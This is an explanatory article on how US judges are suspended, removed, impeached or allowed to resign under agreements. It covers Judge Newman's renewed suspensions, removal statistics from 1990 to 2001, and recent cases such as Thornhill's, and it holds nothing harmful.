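Federal judges with life tenure have no term to run out, and the US Constitution forbids reducing their pay while they hold office. A council of judges in each circuit, or region, handles discipline under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. After a special committee has investigated a complaint, section 354 of title 28 of the US Code allows the council to:

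- order that the judge receive no further cases "on a temporary basis for a time certain";
- censure or reprimand the judge, either privately or publicly;
- ask the judge to retire voluntarily, without the usual length-of-service requirement;
- certify that the judge has a permanent disability, which allows the president to appoint an additional judge.

The council cannot remove a life-tenured judge. If it finds possible grounds for impeachment, it must refer the case to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Councils can also choose much milder sanctions. In February 2026, for example, the Eleventh Circuit's council decided that a private reprimand was enough for a judge it did not name. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the circuit's chief judge first officially identified the judge as Judge Ross in letters that June.

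Federal councils have also used the bar on new cases as an interim measure. In December 2007 the Fifth Circuit's council took certain assignments away from G. Thomas Porteous, a Louisiana trial judge, while the Judicial Conference considered whether to recommend his impeachment. About nine months later it barred him from new cases for two years, and in September 2010 it extended the bar.

### Judge Newman's suspensions

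Pauline Newman has served since 1984 on the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent and trade cases, among others. In 2023 its chief judge, Kimberly Moore, opened a complaint against her. Moore found probable cause to believe that Newman's health had left her unable to do an active judge's work, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid*. A special committee of Moore and two colleagues ordered neuropsychological testing. Newman refused and submitted reports from doctors she had chosen.

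The council has never decided whether Newman has a disability. It disciplined her for refusing the tests. In September 2023 it barred her from hearing cases for a year, and it renewed the bar in September 2024 and August 2025. Under the 2025 order, the council can lift the bar if she cooperates and renew it if she does not.

Newman's new evidence before the third order included a brain scan by a neurosurgeon who concluded that she was fit to serve. The Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit replied in its order, *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025), that such scans are not a standard way to assess cognitive impairment. It also noted that another of Newman's experts had testified that he advised her to take the tests. The council had more than a dozen statements from court employees, some describing memory loss and confusion. Newman denies having any disability.

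Newman also sued, but in August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the dismissal of her case. *DC Circuit Rejects Judge Newman's Appeal in Suspension Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the court held it could consider only whether the Act was unconstitutional on its face, not how her colleagues had applied it. Her lawyer, Greg Dolin, stressed that the panel considered itself bound by an earlier decision and had not endorsed the council's conduct, according to *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman's Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems with Suspension* (IPWatchdog, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

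### When a renewed bar amounts to removal

Newman's first argument, based on the wording of the Act, is that a bar the council can renew every year until she gives in is not "temporary" and has no certain end. Noonan (2026), a commentator on patent law, similarly criticized the suspension for lasting almost three years under a law that calls for temporary ones.

The Judicial Conduct and Disability Committee, a panel of the Judicial Conference, rejected this argument in March 2026. It reasoned that each order had a fixed end date and that the council had reexamined the evidence before renewing. It also cited Porteous as an earlier case of a council extending a suspension. His case is a weak precedent for Newman's. When the council extended his bar in September 2010, the House of Representatives had already impeached him, so a process to decide whether he stayed in office was under way. The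 Senate removed him that December. Newman's bar depends on a stalemate that could last as long as she and the council hold their positions.

The committee did accept a limit, holding that a renewed suspension stays temporary where there is a real prospect of resolving the case, and that each renewal must rest on its own facts. It found that prospect in the medical evidence accumulated since 2024. That evidence accumulated because Newman asked the council to reconsider and submitted a new expert report. Under this test, submitting new material to fight a suspension makes it easier to renew, and a judge who submits nothing may have a better claim that the suspension has become permanent.

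Newman's second argument is that a judge who cannot decide cases has in effect been removed from office, which the Constitution allows only by impeachment. She relied on a 1985 opinion in which Judge Edwards, of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., warned that a suspension could become "the functional equivalent of removal". The committee answered that the Constitution gives judicial power to courts, not to individual judges. Newman kept her title, salary, chambers and a law clerk, and could finish the cases she already had.

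The committee drew on a national commission on judicial discipline, which in 1993 favoured a literal reading of removal over one based on practical effect. On that reading alone, a council could bar a judge from all cases for life without removing her, as long as it kept paying her. The requirement that a bar be temporary prevents this, so the constitutional argument depends on how many times the Act allows a bar to be renewed.

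The council's strongest reply is that Newman can end the suspension herself by taking tests that last a single day. Its lawyers said "the keys" are "in her pocket". Courts use the same reasoning when they jail a witness for refusing to testify, since the witness can leave by answering. A removed judge, by contrast, cannot regain the office by cooperating. The council also argued that the system Congress created would be useless if a judge could defeat an investigation by waiting out one suspension.

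However, this reply holds only if the order to take the tests was justified. If it was not, Newman was being kept from her work for refusing something she had no duty to do. The council that judged the order reasonable consists of her fellow judges, some of whom had supplied information for the original complaint. The committee reviewed the council's findings with deference, and no court has ruled on whether the order was justified in her case. Her lawyers argued that judges could use the same method against any colleague who often dissents, as she does.

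Newman repeatedly said she would take the tests if another circuit took over. The council refused to request a transfer, saying it was deciding only whether she had to take the tests, not whether she was disabled. The committee upheld that refusal but warned that letting her colleagues decide the disability question could raise due process concerns. Transfers are uncommon. Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024) lists 28, and the advocacy group has since updated the count to include Newman's. The group argues that judges should not decide complaints against their closest colleagues.

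Chief Justice John Roberts moved her case to the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026, which became public on 6 October, according to *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not she's mentally fit* (Perez, 2026). The third bar was due to expire on 29 August, though Perez describes her as still fighting her suspension. The committee has said it expects her to keep her promise to be examined. If she does, she will end the refusal that the council treated as misconduct when it suspended her. The remaining question would be whether she is fit to serve, which was the original purpose of the proceedings in 2023.

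In September 2026 a Republican House member introduced a bill to limit judicial suspensions, saying the Newman case had exposed "major flaws" in how the system holds judges to account, according to Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*.

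## Removal from office and impeachment

Removal is the loss of judicial office as a sanction for misconduct. Unlike a suspended judge, who returns to work when the suspension ends, a removed judge does not return and in many states may never serve as a judge again.

Judges also lose office for reasons that involve no misconduct. Voters may defeat them, or a governor or legislature may decline to reappoint them when a term ends. Some states set a mandatory retirement age. In June 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, unanimously upheld the state's age limit against three judges who argued that a 2024 equal rights amendment had abolished it, according to WRVO's *New York's mandatory retirement age for judges to remain in effect* (2026).

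Involuntary retirement for disability is closer to removal, because a disciplinary body can order it. The ground is the judge's inability to do the work rather than a breach of the code, though the two can be hard to separate. Gray describes an Alabama judge, Cothren, whom a disciplinary court suspended in 1998 for the rest of his term, partly for sleeping on the bench. A dissenting member accepted that his blindness, sleep apnea and circadian rhythm disorder might mitigate the sleeping. But they did not excuse his private suggestion that a lawyer walk out of a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) if it touched on how the judge ran his office.

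### When courts remove a judge

Courts describe the threshold for removal in strong but general terms. New York's Court of Appeals reserves removal for "truly egregious" conduct and has added that even extremely poor judgment is not enough. New Jersey's supreme court reserves it for misconduct that is "flagrant and severe", and Wisconsin's generally reserves it for "very serious or repeated violations" of the code. These phrases do not settle close cases, so their meaning has to come from the decisions that apply them.

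The New York court used its phrase in 1993 about a judge named Mazzei, who had twice signed his dead mother's name on a credit card application and misled the bank's investigators. It used the same words in 2016 about a town and village justice who had bullied people on and off the bench and, among other things, used a penalty meant for frivolous litigation to punish a legal services organization (New York Appellate Digest, *Judge’s Egregious Behavior Warranted Removal From Office*, 2016). In 2023 it upheld the removal of a town justice who had brandished a loaded gun at a litigant waiting for his case and had raised funds improperly. The court held that this conduct "transcends poor judgment" (Public Personnel Law, *State Commission on Judicial Conduct determined a Town Court justice should be removed from office*, 2023).

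Remarks alone can also lead to removal. In October 2026 the New York Court of Appeals removed Walter Jones, a town justice in Canandaigua, New York, since 1999, over two incidents in May 2024. He used a racial slur at least three times while telling a story to a court employee and a defence lawyer. Five days later, after a Black defendant with visible facial injuries had accused him of racism, he said from the bench that she had "played the race card". Jones argued that he had been quoting his father to teach a lesson about tolerance. The court found at least the appearance of racial bias (*Canandaigua town justice removed after racial slur and biased comments*, 2026) and rejected his argument that the sanction was too severe (WXXI News, *Court orders removal of Canandaigua town justice*, 2026). It had suspended him with pay in April 2026 while it reviewed the case (*Matter of Jones v New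 York State Commn. on Jud. Conduct*, New York Court of Appeals, 2026).

New York does not use unpaid suspension as a sanction, so the heaviest alternative to removal was censure. Arizona's supreme court had the option of suspension, and in 1994 it suspended a judge who had used profane language and a racial epithet. The suspension lasted for the rest of his term, which had less than six months to run, but the court warned that its decision was not precedent against removing a judge for such conduct.

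When a court can choose suspension, it often asks whether the judge can change. Missouri's supreme court suspended Judge Elliston for only 15 days because it hoped he would correct his conduct. Iowa's court refused to try a supervised suspension for Judge Holien, who had held initial hearings in her office, where others could not attend, and had clashed with almost everyone she dealt with. The court concluded that trying to modify her behaviour would not change her significantly.

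### Removal after a criminal conviction

In about 11 states, a judge convicted of certain crimes loses office once the conviction is final, and nobody considers a lesser sanction. Under Georgia's constitution, the office becomes vacant after a felony conviction. In California, the commission must suspend the judge, then remove the judge when the conviction becomes final. In Colorado, the supreme court both suspends and removes the judge.

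The crimes that trigger automatic removal differ by state. Texas includes every felony and any misdemeanour involving official misconduct. Mississippi includes most felonies but excludes manslaughter and federal tax offences. A conviction that does not trigger automatic removal can still lead to removal through the ordinary process. In 1995 Louisiana's supreme court removed Judge Huckaby for failing to file a federal tax return, a misdemeanour. Arizona's supreme court removed Judge Koch that year for soliciting prostitution, also a misdemeanour.

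### Consequences beyond the lost office

In 2002 at least 16 states barred removed judges from judicial office, although South Carolina's supreme court could lift the bar. Alaska's bar lasted three years. In Louisiana and Washington a removed judge had to wait five years and then persuade the state supreme court to certify a new candidacy. In Texas the tribunal that ordered the removal decided whether to bar the judge from future office. Wisconsin barred removed judges from reappointment and temporary service but apparently not from running for election.

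Louisiana adopted its rule because of a judge named Johnson, who owned a company that supplied pay telephones to inmates of the local jail. The court removed him in November 1996, two months after voters had elected him to another term. He argued that he could still serve the new term, but the court held that its order covered both.

Removal can also affect a judge's right to practise law. In California, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana and North Dakota, a removed judge was suspended from practice until the state supreme court decided otherwise. Arkansas's supreme court decided whether to discipline the judge as a lawyer when it considered removal, and Minnesota referred the question to the body responsible for lawyers.

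In one case in Gray's study, Rhode Island's supreme court ended the pension of Judge Almeida, a retired judge who still heard cases, from the date of its order. He had appointed a lawyer to paid positions in return for about a quarter of the fees, some $40,000 in all. The study does not cover pensions in general.

### Removals from 1990 to 2001

Gray counted 110 judges and former judges whom state disciplinary systems removed from January 1990 through December 2001. The table groups them by misconduct.

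| Where the misconduct lay | Type | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial duties or power (69) | Several kinds of misconduct together | 35 |
| | Neglect of administrative duties, including failure to hand over court money | 14 |
| | Demeanour and abuse of power only | 4 |
| | Crimes connected with the office | 4 |
| | Sexual harassment | 3 |
| | Other | 9 |
| Duties and private conduct (13) | Various combinations | 13 |
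| Private conduct only (28) | Conviction or guilty plea | 9 |
| | Conduct that could have led to charges | 4 |
| | Other | 15 |

Gray's text gives 19 private-conduct cases that ended in a conviction or guilty plea, but it lists only nine, which is the number that fits the total of 28. The last row includes a Georgia municipal judge who had done nothing wrong. The state's supreme court removed him because his mother was mayor of the city, which appointed its judges and drew substantial revenue from the court.

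Most of the removal cases involved more than one act of misconduct. Only four rested entirely on demeanour and abuse of power, so the disciplinary counsel who wanted Judge Eiler removed in Washington for rudeness to litigants had few examples to cite.

### Why New York removed so many

New York accounted for 41 of the 110 removals, five times as many as Florida, which had the second most, partly because of New York's size. The rates below are each state's removals divided by the number of judges under its commission in 2001.

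| State | Judges, 2001 | Removals, 1990–2001 | Removals per 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | about 3,300 | 41 | 12 |
| Florida | over 800 | 8 | just under 10 |
| Mississippi | over 800 | 7 | just under 9 |
| California | 1,610 | 5 | 3 |
| Michigan | 1,058 | 3 | 3 |
| Texas | about 3,533 | 4 | 1 |

New York still comes first, but only slightly ahead of Florida and Mississippi. The larger gap is with California, Michigan and Texas.

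Gray suggests several explanations. New York was one of 14 states without suspension as a sanction, so some judges who would have been suspended elsewhere probably lost their jobs there. Its commission also had more money than most. In 2001 it had $2.13 million and 27 staff, compared with about $706,000 and 15 staff in Texas. But California had no suspension either, and its commission had a larger budget than New York's.

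Town and village courts are another likely factor. Their justices work part-time, and most are not lawyers. They collect fines themselves and must send the money to the state by the tenth of the following month. Ten of the removals involved a failure to do so. Town and village justices made up 67 percent of New York's judges and 76 percent of those removed, 31 of the 41. These courts explain only part of the difference, though, because the ten judges removed from other courts came from a group of roughly 1,100, a rate of about nine per thousand and still three times California's.

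New York's commission can also order removal itself, and the Court of Appeals reviews the order only if the judge requests it. Eighteen of the 41 judges did not request review. This procedure does not seem to have made removal much easier to uphold. The court reduced the sanction in two of the 23 cases it reviewed, or 9 percent, while courts in other states rejected 12 percent of removal recommendations.

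### Departures that the count leaves out

The 110 removals understate how many unfit judges left office. They exclude judges who retired for disability, judges suspended until their terms ended, and 19 who resigned under public agreements. They also exclude the states where disciplinary bodies had no power to remove anyone.

The largest group missing from counts of removed judges is those who left office while a complaint was pending. Gray estimates that about 625 did so from 1990 through 1999, by resigning, retiring, losing re-election, not running again, or dying. Nobody can tell how many of them would have been removed, because most complaints fail and some of these judges had presumably planned to leave anyway.

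In many states, once a judge leaves office, the case ends or only a lighter sanction is available. California's commission decided to remove a judge named Murphy for malingering, then learned that his resignation letter had reached the governor the day before. It had to censure him and bar him from appointments instead. Other states can still remove a former judge, and at least 12 of the 110 had already left when they were removed. Removing them served a practical purpose where it kept them from returning to office.

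### John Skinner and legal incompetence

New York's commission can seek removal within 120 days of a judge's resignation. It used this power against John M. Skinner, a non-lawyer who had been a town justice in Columbia since 2009. He retired on 31 December 2025, with three years of his term left. On 20 April 2026, 110 days later, the commission announced that he should be removed.

*NY judicial watchdog recommends removing judge* (Loudon, 2026) lists the commission's findings against Skinner. He held unauthorized private conversations with defendants and dismissed charges without giving prosecutors the required notice or getting their consent. After dismissing one case, he summoned the complaining witness to court without legal authority. He also accepted a guilty plea from a defendant who spoke limited English, without an interpreter and after an improper private conversation. The commission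 concluded that he did not understand a judge's role or due process.

Robert Tembeckjian, the commission's administrator, distinguished mistakes made in good faith, which litigants can appeal, from disregard or ignorance of fundamental principles. Skinner's record helped to place him in the second category. The commission had censured him in 2018, partly for failing to mechanically record any court proceedings for more than eight years, and it found in 2026 that he had again failed to record proceedings as required.

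Earlier removals for legal incompetence set some precedent. Gray found five town or village justices in New York who lost office at least partly for a pattern of egregious legal error. One, Hamel, had improperly jailed two people for supposedly not paying money he had ordered them to pay. Missouri's supreme court removed Judge Baber in 1993 for lack of competence. Gray cautions that these cases do not show that judges without legal training disregard the law more often, because full-time judges who are lawyers have done so too.

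Skinner did not answer the three charges that the commission served in August 2025, according to the blog Abusive Discretion, and in January 2026 the commission treated them as established. He then had 30 days to request review by the Court of Appeals. If a judge does not request review, the court removes the judge.

The commission announced a similar decision that month against another town justice, Jordon Lilley of Smithville. It found that he had obstructed its investigation and given landlords private legal advice that led to unfair evictions, according to The Evening Sun's *NY Judicial Commission* (2026).

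### Removing a judge whom voters chose

Most states elect at least some of their judges, and removing an elected judge overrides the voters' decision. Courts say they should remove elected judges sparingly for this reason, but they do not accept it as a defence. In three decisions, courts have answered the objection in different ways.

- In Lowery's case, a Texas review court held in 1998 that voters had themselves approved the limit by adopting a constitution that provides for removal. Lowery had asked another judge to report falsely that he had completed required training.
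- In Graham's case, Florida's supreme court held in 1993 that a judge who commits a wrong that *should* erode public confidence must go even if the public still supports the judge. Graham had repeatedly accused other judges and officials of misconduct without a reasonable basis.
- In Doan's case, California's supreme court observed in 1995 that voters had re-elected her with only limited knowledge of her improprieties, because the proceedings were confidential until after the election. Doan had presided over or tried to influence cases involving people to whom she owed money.

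The reply in Doan depends on what voters knew, so it would not help a court remove a judge re-elected after full publicity. That situation may arise in California, where formal proceedings are now public. The court would then need the argument from Lowery or Graham. Lowery's shows that removal is legitimate because the constitution permits it, but this does not settle how much weight a court should give an election in a close case. Graham's leaves the court to judge for itself what ought to damage public confidence.

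Some courts have given weight to a judge's election. In 1997, New York's court reduced a removal to a censure for a judge in his seventies who had been elected for nearly four decades, with no evidence of earlier complaints. This judge, also named Skinner, was apparently the John F. Skinner whom an order on Leagle, a legal reporting site, describes as a justice of the same Columbia court. In 1999, Washington's supreme court cited the voters' choice when it declined to remove Judge Turco for striking or pushing his wife. It suspended him instead, although the term the suspension covered had apparently already ended.

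The objection is stronger against a permanent bar on returning to office. Removal before the end of a term corrects a choice that voters may have made without the facts, but a bar also prevents them from choosing the judge again once they know the facts. The Texas court in Lowery's case held that its reasoning applied to both removal and a bar.

### How Congress impeaches a federal judge

Federal judges with life tenure can lose their office against their will only through impeachment by Congress. The process has three main steps:

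1. A member of the House of Representatives introduces articles of impeachment, which are written charges. They typically go through the House Judiciary Committee.
2. The House votes, and a simple majority impeaches the judge. This is an accusation, and the judge keeps the office.
3. The Senate holds a trial. If two-thirds vote to convict, the judge loses the office.

Articles of impeachment can stall before the second step. The same rules apply to executive officials, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The House voted 211 to 204 to send articles against him back to committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*.

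The House has impeached 15 federal judges, according to Fox News' *Cruz demands impeachment of Boasberg and judge who sentenced Kavanaugh’s attempted assassin*. The Senate convicted eight, most recently Porteous in 2010. The others were acquitted or resigned.

Federal judicial councils cannot remove a judge or stop a judge's salary, so the federal system lacks the unpaid suspension that most states use between censure and removal. Congress need not act when a council's findings point to impeachment. It can also act without waiting for a council, since any House member can propose articles of impeachment.

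### Whether a ruling can justify impeachment

Since March 2025, House members have tried to impeach judges over their decisions. MS NOW's *Cruz backs impeachment effort targeting judges who’ve ruled against the White House* names eight judges who faced Republican resolutions. *Impeachment Resolution Against This Obama-Appointed Judge Has Been Filed. Here's Why* (Vespa, 2026) reports that another resolution, in August 2026, targeted Judge Allison Burroughs, who had blocked the end of Somalis' Temporary Protected Status, a form of immigration relief.

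Two judges drew most of the attention. James Boasberg, in Washington, D.C., faced articles of impeachment in March 2025 for blocking deportations under the Alien Enemies Act. He faced more in November over an investigation in which prosecutors obtained the phone records of some Republican lawmakers, according to Fox News' *SCOOP*. Deborah Boardman, in Maryland, had given an eight-year sentence to a person who tried to murder Justice Brett Kavanaugh, when prosecutors wanted 30 years.

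At a hearing in January 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued for impeaching both judges. He said that judges hold office only during "good behavior" and that impeachable misconduct need not be a crime. He also cited *Federalist* 81, in which Alexander Hamilton described impeachment as a safeguard against judges who misconstrue the will of the legislature. According to Townhall's *Ted Cruz Calls for Impeachment of Two Federal Judges Over ‘Constitutional Injury’* (2026), his examples were John Pickering, removed for drunkenness, mental deterioration and unlawful rulings, and Halsted Ritter, convicted in 1936 for bringing his court into scandal. The White House added that judges who repeatedly issue plainly unlawful rulings to help a political party forfeit their claim to impartiality.

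Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the House had impeached 13 judges since the Senate acquitted Justice Samuel Chase in 1805, none of them for the substance of their rulings. He argued that Congress should keep to that practice. Chief Justice John Roberts said in 2025 that the proper response to a ruling is to appeal, according to MS NOW's *Ask Jordan*. The Justice Department did appeal Boardman's sentence. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, called the hearing part of a scheme to pressure a sitting judge.

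Cruz's examples are better evidence for his claim that impeachable conduct need not be criminal than for impeaching judges over their rulings. Pickering's rulings were only one of the grounds for impeaching him, and Ritter's case was about scandal. Vladeck's history shows how Congress has used its impeachment power but does not establish the limits of that power, so it does not by itself refute Cruz's reading of Hamilton.

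The White House's argument about a record of unlawful rulings resembles the New York commission's distinction in Skinner's case between honest error and disregard of the law. But Skinner ignored basic procedures that nobody disputed, while the complaints about Boasberg and Boardman concern contested questions that higher courts can review. Any conviction would need votes from both parties, since neither holds two-thirds of the Senate.

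## Agreements to resign instead of facing discipline

Far more judges leave office while a complaint is pending than are removed through discipline. Gray estimates about 625 such departures from 1990 through 1999, or roughly 62 a year, compared with about nine removals a year over nearly the same period. Some of these judges died, lost an election or simply left. Others made a resignation agreement, under which the judge leaves office and the commission ends or reduces its case.

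What happens to the case depends on state law and on the terms of any agreement.

| Outcome | Commission's power after the judge leaves | What the public learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resignation ends the case | None | Often little | Moroney, Kansas, 1996 |
| The judge publicly agrees never to return | Can reopen the case if the judge breaks the agreement | The agreement and sometimes the charges | Eisenpress, New York, 2026 |
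| The judge accepts a sanction and then leaves | Usually none needed | The misconduct and the sanction | Allan, Washington, 1994 |
| The case continues against the former judge | Full, or limited to lighter sanctions | The findings and the sanction | Murphy, California, 2001 |

### Resignations that end the case

In 1993, the Louisiana Supreme Court dismissed as moot a recommendation to remove a judge because the judge had resigned. The Kansas Supreme Court did the same in 1996. South Carolina's supreme court kept some power over former judges and reprimanded 23 of them between 1990 and 2001, usually noting that it could not impose a harsher sanction on someone who had left office.

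Where resignation ends the case, a judge can wait to see how strong the evidence against them is and resign just before the ruling. Elizabeth Hapner, a Florida judge, tried this in 1998. According to WFSU's *Inquiry Concerning a Judge* (1998), she resigned after being suspended and argued that the court should dismiss her case because she no longer held office. Gray lists her among the former judges whom Florida removed anyway.

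A disciplinary body can also protect its findings by completing them before the judge leaves office. Joshua Kindred, a federal trial judge in Alaska, resigned in July 2024 while his case was still open. The Ninth Circuit's judicial council had already found that he had created a hostile workplace and lied to investigators. It had also asked him to resign and referred him to the Judicial Conference for possible impeachment. Its findings became public despite his resignation.

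### Public promises in New York and Texas

New York can remove a judge for up to 120 days after the judge resigns, so departing judges have a reason to negotiate. Under the usual agreement, called a stipulation, the judge resigns and promises never to hold judicial office in the state again. The commission closes the case but can reopen it if the judge breaks the promise.

On 28 January 2026, Sherri Eisenpress, a trial judge in Rockland County, signed such an agreement, and the commission accepted it the next day, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Her resignation took effect on 28 April (Monsey Scoop's *Rockland Supreme Court Justice to Step Down, Barred From Future Judicial Office* (2026)). Robert Tembeckjian, the commission's administrator, called the allegations serious and stressed that judges must step aside when they have clear conflicts of interest.

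These agreements do not protect a judge from prosecution. Edward King, a Brooklyn trial judge, resigned at the end of 2025 after the commission began proceedings to remove him over alleged schemes to defraud investors of money held in escrow. His promise never to serve again ended the commission's inquiry, amNewYork reported, but prosecutors still charged him. The Queens Daily Eagle credits the commission's work with leading to his arrest (*How NY's judicial conduct commission's work led to the arrest*).

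The table compares New York's last two years, using figures from Wellsville Regional News (2025) and Abusive Discretion (2026).

| Outcome in New York | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3 | 0 |
| Resigned and publicly promised not to return | 13 | 15 |
| Resigned under investigation without that promise | 7 | 13 |
| Censured | 3 | 7 |
| Admonished | 5 | 3 |

In 2025, 28 judges resigned while under investigation. The zero for removals is inferred from that year's 25 public decisions, which consisted of 15 public promises, seven censures and three admonishments. The commission has said that it will resume its inquiry if any of the 13 judges who resigned without a public promise tries to return to the bench.

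Press accounts disagree about these totals. *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high for fifth year in a row* (Powelson, 2026) reports that 20 judges resigned in 2025, a figure that may differ because it covers only full investigations. It also reports that 363 of the 994 judges publicly disciplined since 1978 were removed or publicly resigned. *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian* (Tembeckjian, 2026) gives the commission's count as 344, made up of 185 removals and 159 permanent resignations. This count is more reliable because it adds up to 994 with the commission's 359 censures and 291 admonitions.

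Public agreements were once much rarer. Gray counted 19 nationwide from 1990 through 2001, and none of those she summarizes came from New York, which alone now makes almost that many in a year.

Texas has a similar arrangement, a "voluntary agreement to resign in lieu of disciplinary action". According to the Texas State Commission on Judicial Conduct, the agreement becomes public as soon as the commission accepts it, and the judge leaves the bench. The commission can use the agreement, and any statement of facts both sides accepted, as evidence in a later proceeding. The rest of the file stays confidential unless the judge breaks a term, which can also lead to further proceedings. The commission resolved five cases this way in fiscal year 2025, though another chart in the same report gives three.

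### Agreed discipline followed by departure

Some judges accept a sanction and also agree to leave office. In June 1994 Washington's commission reprimanded Judge Allan for verbal abuse of staff, vulgar sexual comments and other misconduct. Allan agreed to resign at the end of that year and not to serve again.

North Carolina's supreme court accepted a more lenient bargain in 1997. Among other misconduct, Judge Renfer had written "guilty" in the records of two people who intended to plead not guilty. The court found that her conduct warranted removal but accepted a censure because she had acknowledged wrongdoing, resigned and agreed never to hold judicial office again.

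Missouri's supreme court rejected a bargain in December 2025 because it would have kept the judge in office too long. Matthew Thornhill, a circuit judge, admitted three sets of charges. He had worn an Elvis Presley wig in court around Halloween and played Presley's songs there. He had also promoted his campaign from the bench and given another judge an unrequested character reference in an adoption case. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *In re: The Honorable Matthew E.P. Thornhill* (2025) sets out the terms that he and the commission had negotiated:

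1. The court would suspend him for six months without pay.
2. He would then return to the bench for 18 months.
3. The commission would hold his signed, irrevocable resignation letter and send it to the governor when the 18 months ended.
4. He would never again seek election or appointment as a state or municipal judge in Missouri.

All five commissioners supported this plan. The court rejected it and removed him immediately, on 29 December 2025, with no judge dissenting. "Either Judge Thornhill is fit to serve or he is not," it wrote. The court saw no justification for making him resign if a six-month suspension was enough, and no sense in letting him hear cases for another 18 months if he deserved removal. It also doubted that the state constitution allowed a delayed resignation as a sanction.

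The court thought the wig and the reference deserved serious discipline but not removal. The political remarks decided the outcome. Thornhill had told people in his courtroom that they lived in "Thornhill for Judge Country" and asked whether they had seen his campaign signs. The court reasoned that a litigant could have believed displaying a sign would help win a case. It did not matter whether this was true or that he had meant the remarks as humour.

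The commission's plan is easier to understand as a compromise than as a judgment of Thornhill's fitness. It secured an admission and a definite departure date without a hearing. But Thornhill would have kept hearing cases for 18 months, whereas Eisenpress had to leave within three. The court remarked that anyone who knew Thornhill's "dates of service" could guess why he had agreed to the delay. It did not state the reason, but reaching a pension threshold is an obvious possibility.

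A held resignation letter makes more sense when its use depends on the judge's conduct. In 1999 Wyoming's commission agreed not to submit a letter from Justice Richard Thomas of the state supreme court as long as he circulated his draft opinions on time. He fell behind again in late 2000, and the commission submitted the letter in early 2001. The agreement tested whether he could improve, so the commission did not have to decide in advance whether he was fit.

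### Cases that continue after the judge leaves

In 2001, the case of Patrick Murphy, a Los Angeles judge whom California's Commission on Judicial Performance set out to remove for malingering, tested the commission's power over former judges. According to the commission's *Inquiry Concerning Murphy* (2001), he missed 159½ days of work in 1999, nearly all recorded as sick or personal leave. During that leave he took up to 20 hours of science classes a week, earned mostly A grades and applied to a medical school in the Caribbean. On the application he indicated that he had no disability that would interfere with practising medicine.

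The commission first wrote to the judge about his absences in May 1999. On 4 May 2001 it received a faxed copy of his resignation letter to the governor. The governor's office still had not received the letter on the afternoon of 8 May. The commission voted the next day to remove him and issued its decision on 10 May. If he had already resigned, the decision would instead count as a public censure and a bar on any appointment, assignment or other work from a California state court.

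The commission later confirmed that the letter had reached the governor on 9 May, so the fallback applied. Murphy avoided formal removal and the suspension from legal practice that came with it, but the commission still published its findings in full. It based its decision on the same evidence and gave the same reasons as it would have for removing him.

The commission has since used its power over former judges more often. Between 2022 and 2024 it dropped eight cases when a judge retired, and disciplined a former judicial officer only once, according to Daily Journal's *Judicial watchdog signals tougher stance as retirements no longer shield judges* (2026). In 2025 it disciplined five judges and two court commissioners who had left the bench. The California Commission on Judicial Performance reports that it closed no case that year without discipline because a judge had resigned or retired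 during an investigation. It may still close such a case and decide whether to refer the matter to another body, such as the State Bar.

One of the seven was William Murray, an appeal court justice who retired in January 2022. The commission charged him with neglect of duty in June 2025 and censured him that December under an agreement that barred him from judicial service (Abusive Discretion (2025)). Randall Miller, a lawyer who represented Murray and two other former judges disciplined in 2025, told the *Daily Journal* that retirement now has "far less value than in the past" as a bargaining tool.

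### What the bargain gains and gives up

A resignation agreement takes a judge off the bench sooner and with less risk than a contested case. Murphy stopped working in June 2000 but drew his salary until 4 May 2001. At the $118,000 a year reported in Los Angeles Times' *Panel Dawdles, Some Judges Stray*, those 11 months cost the state more than $100,000. The commission could have barred him from sitting while his case was pending, but only on full pay. An agreement also spares the commission a trial, which in Murray's case would have involved 34 witnesses, according to Daily Journal's *CJP settles discipline charges against retired 3rd District justice* (2025).

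If discipline is meant to protect the public rather than to punish, a judge's permanent resignation achieves most of what removal would. The objections to these agreements concern public confidence, deterrence and what the judge can do after resigning.

An agreement may leave it unclear whether the charges were true. Of the four Texas judges whose 2001 agreements Gray summarizes, two denied the charges and a third did not admit them. One of the two who denied them was accused of sexual misconduct, giving cash to witnesses and submitting a false affidavit. Requiring an admission or an agreed statement of facts addresses this problem but makes settlement less attractive, since a judge who faces a lawsuit or prosecution over the same events has a strong reason not to admit anything. Continuing the case to a decision, as California did with Murphy, avoids that difficulty but requires a full proceeding.

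Agreements to resign also deprive later courts of precedent. If New York's commission removed nobody in 2025, it added no removal decision to guide its next case. The loss matters more in small states, which have few formal cases. A court or commission can limit the loss by publishing a reasoned decision on agreed facts, as North Carolina's did for Renfer.

None of the agreements in Gray's study mentions a pension. Leaving office promptly stops a judge from earning further pension rights but does not affect those already earned. Taking back money requires a separate power, which courts have used in contested cases. Rhode Island's supreme court ended Judge Almeida's pension. In 1998, Indiana's supreme court fined a former judge named Edwards $100,000 and offered to suspend the fine if he repaid his salaries as a part-time court commissioner and a city attorney.

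The value of a resigning judge's promise not to return to office depends on its scope. In 1997 an Arkansas judge, Morley, who faced 26 charges including assault and selling drugs, promised never again to be a judge in Arkansas, but the promise did not cover other states. In 1991 a Washington court commissioner, Adams, promised not to hold judicial office in any state. Another Washington agreement let the commission share information with government agencies and judicial qualifications bodies, which would help a state considering the former judge for a post. A 2001 Texas agreement barred a retired justice of the peace from performing weddings and allowed the state's commission to seek a court injunction to enforce it.

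A judge's promise to give up judicial office does not restrict later work as a lawyer, but bar authorities can act separately. James Breslin, a New Jersey municipal judge, resigned in January 2002 after an advisory committee recommended proceedings to remove him. That March, the New Jersey Supreme Court (2002) decided a disciplinary case against him as a lawyer.

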